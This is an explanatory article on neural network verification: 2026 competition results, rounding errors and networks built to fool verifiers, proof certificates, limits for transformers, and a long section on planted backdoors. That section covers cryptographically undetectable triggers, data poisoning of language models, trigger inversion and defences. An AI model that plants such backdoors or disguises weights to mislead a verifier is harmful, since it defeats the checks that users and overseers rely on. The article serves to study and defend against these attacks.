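| SAT ReLU | 2–100 | 49 / 50 | 0 / 50 |
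| ml4acopf (power grids) | 22–402 | 3 / 6 | 0 / 62 |
| Collins (aircraft maintenance) | 400–800 | 17 / 17 | 1 / 45 |
| Distribution shift | 792 | 8 / 8 | 0 / 64 |
| Metaroom | 5,376 | 4 / 6 | 0 / 93 |

On ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks, SobolBox answered 157 of 186 problems without an error. It found 42 of the 47 known counterexamples, usually in less than half a second, and four more than SuperSimple found with PGD. It didn't claim that the property held in any of the other five cases. Its unsound "holds" answers almost all took between 65 and 70 seconds, however hard the problem was for other tools, while α,β-CROWN usually proved the same properties in less than three seconds.

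All 115 of those "holds" answers were right. If we treat them as a random sample, the true error rate on similar problems is probably below about 2.6 per cent. That estimate doesn't apply to other networks, even ones with the same number of inputs.

The cGAN networks also have five inputs, but up to 68 million parameters. One part of each network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The property to verify is that the estimated distance stays close to the requested one. SobolBox gave 19 correct answers and two wrong ones, which left it with −110 points and a score of zero.

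SobolBox's two wrong answers were on properties that other tools refuted. In each case it must have either declared a false property true or submitted an invalid counterexample, and the published totals don't show which. It also received credit for nine "holds" answers, one more than any other tool, because the rules count an unrefuted answer as correct. If both wrong answers were also "holds", then 2 of its 11 "holds" answers on this benchmark were wrong.

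SobolBox came twelfth of 13, partly because it entered fewer than half of the benchmarks. It was often good at falsification on those it did enter. Excluding safeNLP, it found 152 counterexamples on the other ten, compared with 165 for α,β-CROWN. On safeNLP, it found less than a third of the 662 known counterexamples, while SuperSimple found all of them with PGD. The time limit on safeNLP averaged only 20 seconds, much less than SobolBox's full search took on ACAS Xu, and a gradient is also a much better guide with 30 inputs.

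More processing time would not make SobolBox's "holds" answers sound. SobolBox also rejects networks with more than 21,201 inputs, because its Sobol generator doesn't support them. That excludes VGG-16 properties in which all 150,528 colour values may change.

### One failure among 2^n inputs

All these searches depend on scores that improve near a failure. Suppose a network has n inputs that can each be 0 or 1, exactly one of the 2^n combinations fails, and every other combination gets the same score. A trial that misses the failure rules out only that combination. The search has no basis for selecting one candidate over another, so mutating an old candidate is no better than choosing a new one at random.

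If the failure is equally likely to be anywhere, it is equally likely to turn up on the first trial, the last, or any in between. A search that never repeats a combination therefore needs

(1 + 2^n)/2 ≈ 2^(n−1)

trials on average. No black-box method can do better, whether it uses a swarm, a population or a language model to choose the next input. For n = 100 this is about 6 × 10^29 trials, which would take a computer that makes a billion trials a second about 20 trillion years. After a million failed trials, the chance that the search has missed the failure is still almost exactly 100 per cent.

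If the score instead gave partial credit, by counting the inputs that match the failing combination, a search could start from any combination, flip one input at a time and keep each flip that raises the score. It would need at most 101 trials.

Access to the weights can help just as much. A single ReLU, like those that encoded clauses in the section on logic formulas, can create such a failure. With 100 inputs, a black-box search would need the full 2^99 trials, but anyone who can read the weights can find the failure immediately by setting each input with a positive weight to 1 and the others to 0. This works only because the weights reveal the failing combination, and someone who deliberately plants a trigger would try to hide it.

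## Networks that were proven safe and still failed: rounding errors and solver bugs

SobolBox's "holds" answers are openly unsound, but verifiers that are sound in theory have also certified networks that fail. Some of these verifiers had bugs. Others were correct for exact real-number arithmetic, but the computer that ran the network rounded almost every result.

### The order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, so there are gaps between large numbers. Near 100,000,000 the gap is 8. A computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 has to round the result back to 100,000,000, which means that the order of a calculation matters:

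- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Suppose a ReLU receives this sum minus 0.5. It outputs 0 with the first order of addition and 0.5 with the second, although the weights are the same. Software libraries choose the order mainly for speed, and a graphics processor may add the terms differently from an ordinary processor.

Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, so these errors change the answer only when the margin is close to zero.

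### Counterexamples to proven properties

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, went looking for such margins. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the mixed-integer formulation to Gurobi, and two small image classifiers, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. Their search had three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove that the network is robust around it.
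2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted image with the smallest margin.
3. Change patches of that image at random, by at most 2 × 10^-7 per value, and keep the changes that lower the margin when the real software runs the network.

They tried this on 32 images from each collection, with five ways of computing a convolution in the PyTorch library. In 82 of the 320 cases they found a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify had reported as proven. In 18 of these, the image from the second step was already a counterexample without any random changes. The Winograd method, which is fast but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the 82.

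The researchers had to darken the images to bring them this close to the boundary, so the result doesn't suggest that a quarter of ordinary proofs are wrong. But an attacker can also choose which image to submit. Jia and Rinard warn that requiring a slightly larger radius or margin than necessary does not guarantee safety, because the size of the error depends on the network.

The researchers demonstrated this with CROWN, whose loose bounds happen to give it some protection. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones, so they built a network that would expose the problem. One of the network's two scores is always 10^-7, and the other comes from a ReLU that is always off in exact arithmetic. CROWN proved the network robust, but rounding can turn the ReLU on, and the researchers found counterexamples for all five implementations. The scores are unusually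 small, but multiplying both by 10^7 would bring them into an ordinary range.

### A network built to mislead its verifier

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that made MIPVerify miss a much larger failure. The network has one input between 0 and 1 and two possible labels. The largest possible total in one of its neurons is ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge weight. The correct value is 1, but a computer using 64-bit numbers can get 0 when ω is above 2^53, unless it adds the 1 last.

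Whoever deploys the network can make sure that the 1 is added last, but MIPVerify passes the problem to a solver, which rearranges the sums in ways that are hard to control. If the solver gets 0, the neuron seems to be always off and every input seems to have the same label. Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 combinations of ω and another weight with three different solvers. In every test, MIPVerify wrongly reported that the label never changes.

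A weight of 2^54 is easy to notice, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 extra layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights, which average about 6.5 for 20 layers and 2.1 for 50. With a product of 2^54, more than 92 per cent of the disguised networks still misled MIPVerify with all three solvers, and larger products always did. Making very small changes to the weights defeats this attack, but the researchers expect that others are possible.

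### Allowing for rounding

A verifier can account for rounding errors with *outward rounding*, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the sum above, 100,000,001 lies between the 32-bit numbers 100,000,000 and 100,000,008. Subtracting 100,000,000 gives a range from 0 to 8, which is loose but contains the true value.

This makes the verifier correct for exact real-number arithmetic, but not necessarily for the deployed network. A verifier using 64-bit numbers gets exactly 1, while a network using 32-bit numbers may still output 0. To cover that network, the verifier must also allow for the network's rounding. Adding n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, gives an error of at most about (n − 1) × 2^-24 times the sum of their sizes. For the three numbers above, that bound is about 24. For 1,000 numbers of size 1, it is about 0.06, and the verifier has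 to carry this error into the next layer. The actual error is usually far smaller, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

Jia and Rinard note that some incomplete verifiers already keep bounds of this kind. But the bounds assume a particular way of running the network, and a faster convolution method or a lower-precision chip can invalidate them. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers state which implementations a guarantee covers. Solvers that calculate with exact fractions would remove the verifier's own errors, but their results hold only for a network that also runs exactly. They knew of no deep learning library that could run one this way.

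### Verifying every bit

Integer arithmetic gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers fit in the available bits, so quantised networks avoid the problem. A solver can represent each integer by its bits and reproduce the deployed calculation exactly.

Verifying a network with its rounding modelled exactly takes a lot of computation. In the networks that Henzinger and colleagues proved PSPACE-hard to verify, each neuron computes a weighted sum, divides it by a power of two, rounds down and cuts off values outside the permitted range. A graph of its output is a staircase with up to 256 levels for 8-bit numbers, whereas a ReLU has only two straight pieces. Linear programming works well on ReLUs but is very inefficient on staircases.

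Henzinger and his co-authors made bit-exact verification up to three orders of magnitude faster by shortening the formulas. They fixed values that they could determine in advance, gave each number only as many bits as it needed, and removed repeated calculations. Earlier bit-exact tools could handle only much smaller networks than verifiers for real numbers could, so much of the speedup went towards closing that gap. Verifying the original network before quantising it is not enough, because a property can hold at one precision and fail at another. Henzinger and Lechner had found networks where this happens in practice in earlier work with Mirco Giacobbe.

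Jia and Rinard suggest rounding inside the network as a compromise. If a neuron's exact total is always a multiple of 0.01, and the rounding error is always below 0.005, rounding the computed total to the nearest multiple of 0.01 restores the exact total on any hardware.

### Counterexamples near the boundary

Rounding also affects the competition, whose organisers have to decide whether a submitted counterexample is real. They used to accept inputs slightly outside the permitted set, but stopped because a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, X is all numbers from 0 to 1, and the output must stay below 1.00005. The property holds, because the output never exceeds 1. But if the rules tolerate an error of 0.0001 in the input, another tool can refute the property by submitting 1.0001.

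The 2026 rules therefore allow a tolerance (10^-4) only for the output. The organisers compute the output on an ordinary processor with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks.

In effect, a network's output is now whatever ONNX Runtime computes. An input like Jia and Rinard's, which violates the property only because of rounding, is a valid counterexample if it also does so in ONNX Runtime. A tool that had correctly proved the property in exact real arithmetic would then lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs extremely close to the boundary may fall on either side depending on how the computation is carried out, and call the rule a compromise.

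### The wrong answers of 2026

The competition recorded 1,135 wrong answers in its regular track. Adding up the penalties on each benchmark shows where they occurred:

| Tool | Wrong answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP 661, 16 others 294 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, MalBeWare 2, ACAS Xu 1, Cersyve 1 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU 14 |
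| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN 2 |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench 1 |

These totals mix two very different mistakes. A tool that reports "holds" for a false property could certify a dangerous network, whereas one that reports "violated" without a valid counterexample has at worst raised a false alarm, and may be right that the property is violated.

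In a few cases the totals show which kind of mistake a tool made. ACT found valid counterexamples for 46 of the 47 false properties of ACAS Xu, so at least two of its three wrong answers there must have reported violations of properties that hold. Similarly, at least 15 of Agate's wrong answers reported violations of properties that no tool refuted. Agate received no credit for any counterexample, which is consistent with the bug that spoiled its output. The totals don't show which kind of mistake the other 1,118 wrong answers were, so they don't identify any false proofs.

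The table doesn't include false proofs that nobody has refuted. In 2026, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. ACT may be better at this kind of network, or some of its proofs may be false. Marabou also had a perfect record on vision transformers in 2023, until people discovered that its proofs were unsound.

ACT tests itself by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the results with the bounds it has computed. A result outside the bounds reveals a bug, but even if every result falls inside, the bounds may still be wrong for other inputs.

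### Proofs that another program can check

SAT solvers deal with this problem by writing out a proof that a separate program checks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues for the same approach in neural network verifiers, because they are usually too complex to prove correct, while a checker can be simple enough.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a certificate for simplex-based verifiers such as Marabou. The certificate is a tree that follows the verifier's search. Each branching point is a case split, and each leaf contains a proof that the constraints for that case contradict each other. The tree can also contain *lemmas*, which justify tighter bounds.

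The two-ReLU network from the introduction gives a complete example. The ReLUs receive x and −x and output f1 and f2, and y = f1 + f2. The verifier has to prove that y cannot reach 1.5 for any x between −1 and 1. It splits on the first ReLU:

- **On:** x is at least 0 and f1 = x. A lemma says that f2 = 0, because −x is not positive. Adding the equations gives y − x = 0. But y is at least 1.5 and x is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.5.
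- **Off:** x is at most 0 and f1 = 0. A lemma says that f2 = −x. Adding the equations gives y + x = 0. But y is at least 1.5 and x is at least −1, so the left side is again at least 0.5.

For each leaf, the certificate only has to list a multiplier for each equation. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case and that the certificate's lemmas follow, then multiplies the equations and adds them once per leaf. It doesn't have to search for splits or multipliers, because the certificate supplies them.

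The certificate grows with the search tree. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network for the first ACAS Xu property. A tree of that size, with a multiplier for each of the roughly 305 equations at every leaf, would contain about 11 million numbers and take up 90 megabytes, before counting any lemmas. If another ReLU doubles the number of leaves, it also doubles the size of the certificate. The verifier also spends time recording the reason for each bound.

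*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes reducing this overhead by proving the property for a smaller network. If the smaller network's output is never below the original's, any upper limit proved for the smaller network also holds for the original. One part of the certificate proves this relationship, and another proves the property of the smaller network. The method refines the smaller network until a verifier can prove the property, and only then produces a certificate, so it produces no proofs for failed attempts. The verifier used during refinement can be one that doesn't produce proofs.

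### Checking the checker

Marabou's first checker was part of Marabou itself and used floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors too. Such errors hardly matter if the left side of a contradiction is at least 0.5, but if it is only 10^-12 above zero, the contradiction may be the result of rounding. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement that calculates with unlimited precision and has several modes that trade reliability for speed. It is written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) reports formal guarantees for the checker, including a proof of the Farkas lemma.

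An exact checker would have rejected any certificate for Zombori's networks, because the property is false and so has no valid proof. It might still have accepted certificates for Jia and Rinard's images, because those properties may well be true for real numbers, and the failures arise when the deployed network rounds. A checker also cannot detect that a verifier has translated the network into the wrong equations, unless the checker derives the equations itself.

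The competition does not yet require such proofs, although Ladner and colleagues cite growing research on them, including work by NeuralSAT's developers on generating and checking them. Requiring them would take a common proof format that suits both simplex-based verifiers and the leading tools, which compute bounds for large batches of cases on graphics processors. The competition has only recently settled on a precise format even for its questions. The first version of VNN-LIB, its specification language, had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the programs differed in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar.

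## Planted backdoors: a failure that no efficient search can find

A *backdoor* is a failure that someone plants in a network on purpose, unlike the accidental failures caused by rounding errors and software bugs. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but gives an answer the attacker chose when the input contains a secret *trigger*, such as a small sticker in one corner of a photograph. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because test images almost never contain the trigger.

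In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for deciding on loans. The company could later secretly sell applicants a way to get their loans approved by changing a few digits of the amount they ask for. The bank can measure the network's accuracy on past applications, but it can't try every possible application. The company can use cryptography to make the trigger impossible for anyone else to find in a reasonable time.

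### One-way functions

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. More exactly, F is one-way if a computer can calculate F(x) in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time method, given F(x) for a random x, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that F maps to that value.

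Suppose a network fails only on inputs x for which F(x) equals one particular value. Whoever picked an x and computed that value from it knows a failure, but anyone else has to reverse F to find one. A program that reliably found the failures of such networks in polynomial time would therefore break any cryptography that relies on F being hard to reverse. This applies to solvers, gradient methods, evolutionary programs and any future method, even if it can read every weight.

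NP-hardness is a weaker obstacle, because it means only that some networks are hard to search. A one-way function is hard to reverse for nearly every random input, so an attacker can produce hard cases at will and know the answer to each. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

The argument rules out only efficient search. Trying all 2^128 values of a 128-bit secret would eventually find the trigger, and so would a complete verifier, but neither would finish in a reasonable time. A sound verifier with a time limit would return "unknown", while an unsound tool such as SobolBox could wrongly report that the property holds.

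### What "undetectable" means

In Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, a backdoor comes with a key that lets its holder flip the network's answer by slightly changing the input. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no polynomial-time test can do noticeably better than guessing at telling the network from one that the same training procedure produced honestly.

With *query access*, the tester can only choose inputs and look at the outputs. With *white-box* access, the tester also sees the full network, including its weights. The paper proves these results:

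| Network | Assumption | Undetectable to a tester with |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | One-way functions exist | query access |
| One hidden layer of cosines, with random first-layer weights | Certain lattice problems are hard | white-box access |
| One hidden layer of ReLUs, with random first-layer weights | Sparse PCA is hard | white-box access |

The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers believe they are hard even for quantum computers. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a weak signal that affects only a few coordinates of otherwise random data.

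The backdoor that works in any classifier may look suspicious to someone who reads the network's weights. Even then, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the network's output differs from the original's. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help an observer make new ones.

In the cosine and ReLU networks, inspecting the weights does not even show that there is a backdoor. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. However, anyone who sees the backdoor in use can copy it. These networks are also unusual because training adjusts only the output layer and leaves the first layer random. Goldwasser and her co-authors call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training by gradient descent.

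The cosine result limits what verifiers can prove. In the backdoored network, every input has a close neighbour with the opposite label, so a sound verifier can never prove local robustness at a radius that includes the attacker's change. If a fast verifier often proved it for honest networks from the same training procedure, its answers could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. A fast, sound verifier must therefore fail to prove robustness at that radius for almost all honest networks too, even if they are robust.

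The change can be small, because the number of altered values can grow as slowly as any fixed positive power of the number of inputs. For example, VGG-16 takes 150,528 colour values as input, and the fourth root of that number is about 20.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Most attackers in the research literature don't use cryptography. They *poison* the training data with examples that carry the trigger and a false label, and the network learns to associate the two. A defender can then try to reconstruct the trigger by optimisation, which researchers call *trigger inversion*.

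*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that looks for the smallest input change that consistently makes a network give a chosen label. The defender repeats the search for each label, using gradients to adjust both the pattern of the change and the area it covers. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the network probably has a backdoor.

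The pattern a search recovers often looks little like the attacker's. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites evidence that other patterns can set off the same backdoor, which makes the search easier because the defender needs to find only one. But *Isolate Trigger* (2025) warns that an imprecise search may recover ordinary features of a class instead of the trigger. Its more precise method detected backdoors with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy on small datasets of digits, traffic signs and faces. For models that link images and text, *InverTune* (2025) reports that reconstructing the trigger typically takes only a few hundred steps.

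In language models, a trigger consists of separate *tokens* (words or pieces of words), so *CSO-LLM* (2026) builds it up one token at a time. It ranks all single tokens, keeps the best few, tries adding another token to each, and stops when the score barely improves. If the maximum length is too short, the search may find only part of the trigger, although *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that this can be enough to detect the backdoor. The method works only if part of the trigger already has some effect, and an attacker can use a one-way function to make sure that it has none.

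IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI in which teams competed to detect backdoors. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. Looking for statistical anomalies in the weights was faster but worked much less well on large models. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. Nobody found a way to remove a known backdoor completely without damaging the network's normal performance.

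### Proving that no small trigger exists

A verifier can sometimes prove that no trigger up to a given size exists. For example, a patch of 3 × 3 pixels on a handwritten digit has 676 possible positions and about 5 × 10^21 possible patterns at each. For one image and one position, the claim that no pattern produces the label 7 is an ordinary verification property in which only nine pixels vary.

If the verifier proves this for every position on one image, no such patch can turn every image into a 7. But the proof doesn't rule out a patch that works on 90 per cent of images, which would still be a serious backdoor. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) therefore combines proofs with random sampling.

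To see why sampling helps, suppose a patch works on 90 per cent of images. It then works on all five images in a random set 59 per cent of the time, and when it does, no sound verifier can prove that the set has no common trigger. The verifier would therefore succeed on 20 random sets in a row less than once in 50 million attempts.

The paper tested MNIST digit classifiers. It verified most of the backdoor-free networks and generated working triggers for backdoored ones. The guarantee covers only triggers within the stated limits, so it does not rule out a larger patch or a change spread over the whole image.

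Without sampling, deciding whether a single patch can give every image in a set the chosen label is harder than ordinary verification. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that this problem is Σ2P-complete for ReLU networks. Σ2P contains NP and is probably larger. One run of the network can confirm an ordinary counterexample, but confirming a trigger means checking every image that could carry it, which is itself a verification problem.

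### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the network on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averaging the outputs. This works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. But more noise makes the network less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger change.

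They also suggest that the company prove to the bank that it ran the training algorithm correctly. Since the attacker may have tampered only with the random numbers, the bank would have to supply those itself or make sure they were really random.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, develop a more general approach, which they compare to washing one's hands: it removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 27 and 48, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for three results:

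- 27 + 60 = 87
- 48 − 60 = 88 (modulo 100)
- 87 + 88 = 75 (modulo 100)

Each answer has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, so the final result is right more than half the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user never has to ask for 27 + 48 directly, so it doesn't matter if the program gets that sum wrong.

The same idea works for a network whose correct outputs lie close to a linear function. Suppose the correct output is 3x + 2 and the attacker has changed the network's answer at x = 4 from 14 to 0. The defender queries the network at x = 1 and x = 3, gets 5 and 11, and extends the line through them to get 14 at x = 4. When the network has several inputs, the defender chooses two random points on a line with the point to be corrected, repeats this several times and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't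 grow with the number of inputs, and the defender needs no labelled examples. Learning the function from scratch would take at least about as many examples as there are inputs.

Adding noise doesn't protect against an attacker who has corrupted a whole neighbourhood of the input, because every noisy copy falls inside that neighbourhood. This method instead uses points from all over the input space, and an accurate network is right at nearly all of them. But extending a line magnifies small errors, by a factor that can be proportional to the number of inputs. The paper reduces this growth somewhat when the errors in the true labels are random, and it extends the method to polynomials.

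It also shows how to clean an entire network if the true labels follow certain simple rules, such as a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect network only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses fresh examples to work out how much each one matters.

These guarantees require no trust in the network, whose average accuracy the defender can test, but they do require the true labels to have a known structure. Without such structure, the answers at other inputs do not help determine the correct answer at the input in question, and the paper shows that cleaning the network is then no easier than training a new one. Its theorems do not establish that labels for photographs or text have a suitable structure.

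### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance may still recognise it when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
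3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must differ from f at the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it together with both functions could make the two cases look identical.

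If computing time is unlimited, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the *VC dimension* of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is.

To win, the defender uses the suspect function to label a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from that sample, and compares the two functions at the input in question. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20 per cent chance of including one whose label the attacker changed. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. For a class with d = 1,000, the defender wins at least about 98.5 per cent of the time.

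A cryptographic trigger affects so few inputs that it easily meets the condition on ε, but the general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time defender can win for any class of functions that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples. They also prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size logic circuits, assuming one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. Neural networks can compute any polynomial-size circuit, so under these assumptions no efficient defence works for all networks.

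Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and each input bit is random. The chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep is less than one in a million. An attacker who can change the answer on no more than one input in 2^60 almost always needs a leaf more than 30 questions deep in the new tree. The defender can therefore run the new tree once and raise an alarm if the path is that long. A similar check for neural networks would be very useful, but Christiano and his co-authors know of few examples of defences that work this way.

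### Sabotage and ordinary training

The theorems support the claim that an adversary can make every efficient search fail, if the cryptographic assumptions hold. But the adversary needs more control than many attackers have. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. These attackers therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

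Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. Under a harder rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on the sum, modulo 1,024, of all 16 numbers multiplied by secret weights. Neither side's models then did better than guessing on new lists, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

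The defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, which can be the hardest part. In another experiment, the backdoor activated only when several secret strings appeared together, and the defender used trigger inversion to find likely examples. With three to eight strings, this defender needed roughly three times as many examples as one given correct labels. With ten strings, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding.

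There is much less support for the claim that ordinary training produces failures that no efficient search can find. Reese and colleagues found "natural" trojans, which arise without an attacker when a network learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. These trojans were found by searching, so they are not the cryptographic kind. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, though they find it more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense.

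This evidence has a gap, because nobody would notice a failure that no search can find. Kaneko's theorem doesn't close the gap, because it covers only rules that a network learns from its training labels, and an accidental failure may concern inputs unlike any in the training data.

The theorems show that no efficient method can settle every property of every network, but a verifier can still prove some properties. If a sound verifier proves a property for every input in X, no trigger in X can violate it, even if an attacker built the network. However, an attacker can prevent the verifier from finishing or put the trigger outside X. An "unknown" result is therefore more worrying for a network from an untrusted supplier than for one the user trained with random numbers they chose themselves.

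## The prompts of a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) gives about 10^90 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

There are about as many possible 378-token prompts as possible images of the size used in MNIST. Verifiers routinely prove or disprove properties that cover even larger sets of images, because they reason about the network's weights. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), this is practical only for sets of inputs with a compact description that a program can reason about as a whole, such as all sentences that follow a certain pattern.

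### Nothing between two words

For an image, a verifier can bound the network's output over every pixel brightness between two limits. Words have no such range, because there are no values between "cat" and "dog". But a language model first turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and a verifier can bound the model's output as each of those numbers varies within a small range.

Such a box contains infinitely many points, but hardly any of them are embeddings of real tokens. A counterexample in the box may therefore not match any prompt that someone could type, and a proof about the whole box may cover only one real prompt, the one at its centre.

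A box also represents only some of the ways to change a sentence. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that changes to embeddings capture only replacing one word with another. Inserting a word at the start shifts every later word by one position, so nearly every position in the input changes. The paper's method, ARC-Tran, is meant to cover insertions, deletions and swaps as well, in the type of model that generates text.

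A developer could check every one-token replacement in a 20-token prompt without a verifier, by running all of the roughly two million prompts this produces, but replacing two tokens produces about 1.9 trillion prompts.

### Multiplying two unknowns

In the networks described so far, each layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights. A *transformer*, the design behind most large language models, also multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. In its *attention* layers, every token produces two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The model multiplies one token's query by the other tokens' keys to calculate how much each of those tokens should influence the first. When the prompt can vary, both the queries and the keys are uncertain.

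If a query is q = 1 + x and a key is k = 1 − x, for x from −1 to 1, their product is 1 − x², which never exceeds 1. Interval bounds allow a product as large as 4, because q and k can each reach 2.

Linear inequalities give a tighter bound. Neither q nor k exceeds 2, so their product is at most 2k and at most 2q. Since q + k = 2, one of them is at most 1, so the product is at most 2. If the verifier also splits at x = 0, then in the upper half q is at least 1 and k is at most 1, so (q − 1)(1 − k) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives qk ≤ q + k − 1 = 1. The same argument works for the other half.

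One split is enough here only because the product peaks exactly where the verifier splits. A product is curved on every interval, unlike a ReLU, which is linear on each side of zero. Splitting therefore reduces the error but may not remove it, and fixing every ReLU does not make a network with products linear.

The model then applies the *softmax* function, which converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so a change in one score affects every share. Winninger (2025) explains that ordinary zonotopes represent this function imprecisely. Richer shapes can represent it better, but existing methods for them take exponential time. Winninger proposes a faster approximation, but warns that its bounds may be too loose and that it needs more work before it is usable for large language models.

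Developers could instead train a model whose output cannot change more than K times as fast as its input, which is called a *Lipschitz* constraint. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this constraint is poorly suited to language. The limits multiply across layers, so if each of 12 layers can double a change, the guarantee for the whole model allows it to grow 4,096 times. A strict limit also forces attention to spread out, so the model can no longer pick out one important word. And some small edits, such as adding "not" to an instruction, should have a large effect.

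### Vision transformers in the competition

The transformers in the 2026 competition's regular track are very small. One benchmark consists of two *vision transformers*, which cut an image into patches and treat the patches much like words. The first has two layers and divides each CIFAR-10 photograph into four patches, and the second has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and classify about 60 per cent of test images correctly.

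The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, also changed the design. Transformers normally rescale the numbers in each layer by an amount that depends on the input, but these networks use a fixed amount after training, which is easier to bound. Each pixel value may change by at most 1/255, and the time limit is 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Proved (of 200) | Score |
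|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 61.5 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 55.5 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 35.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 31.5 |
| n2v | 20 | 10.0 |

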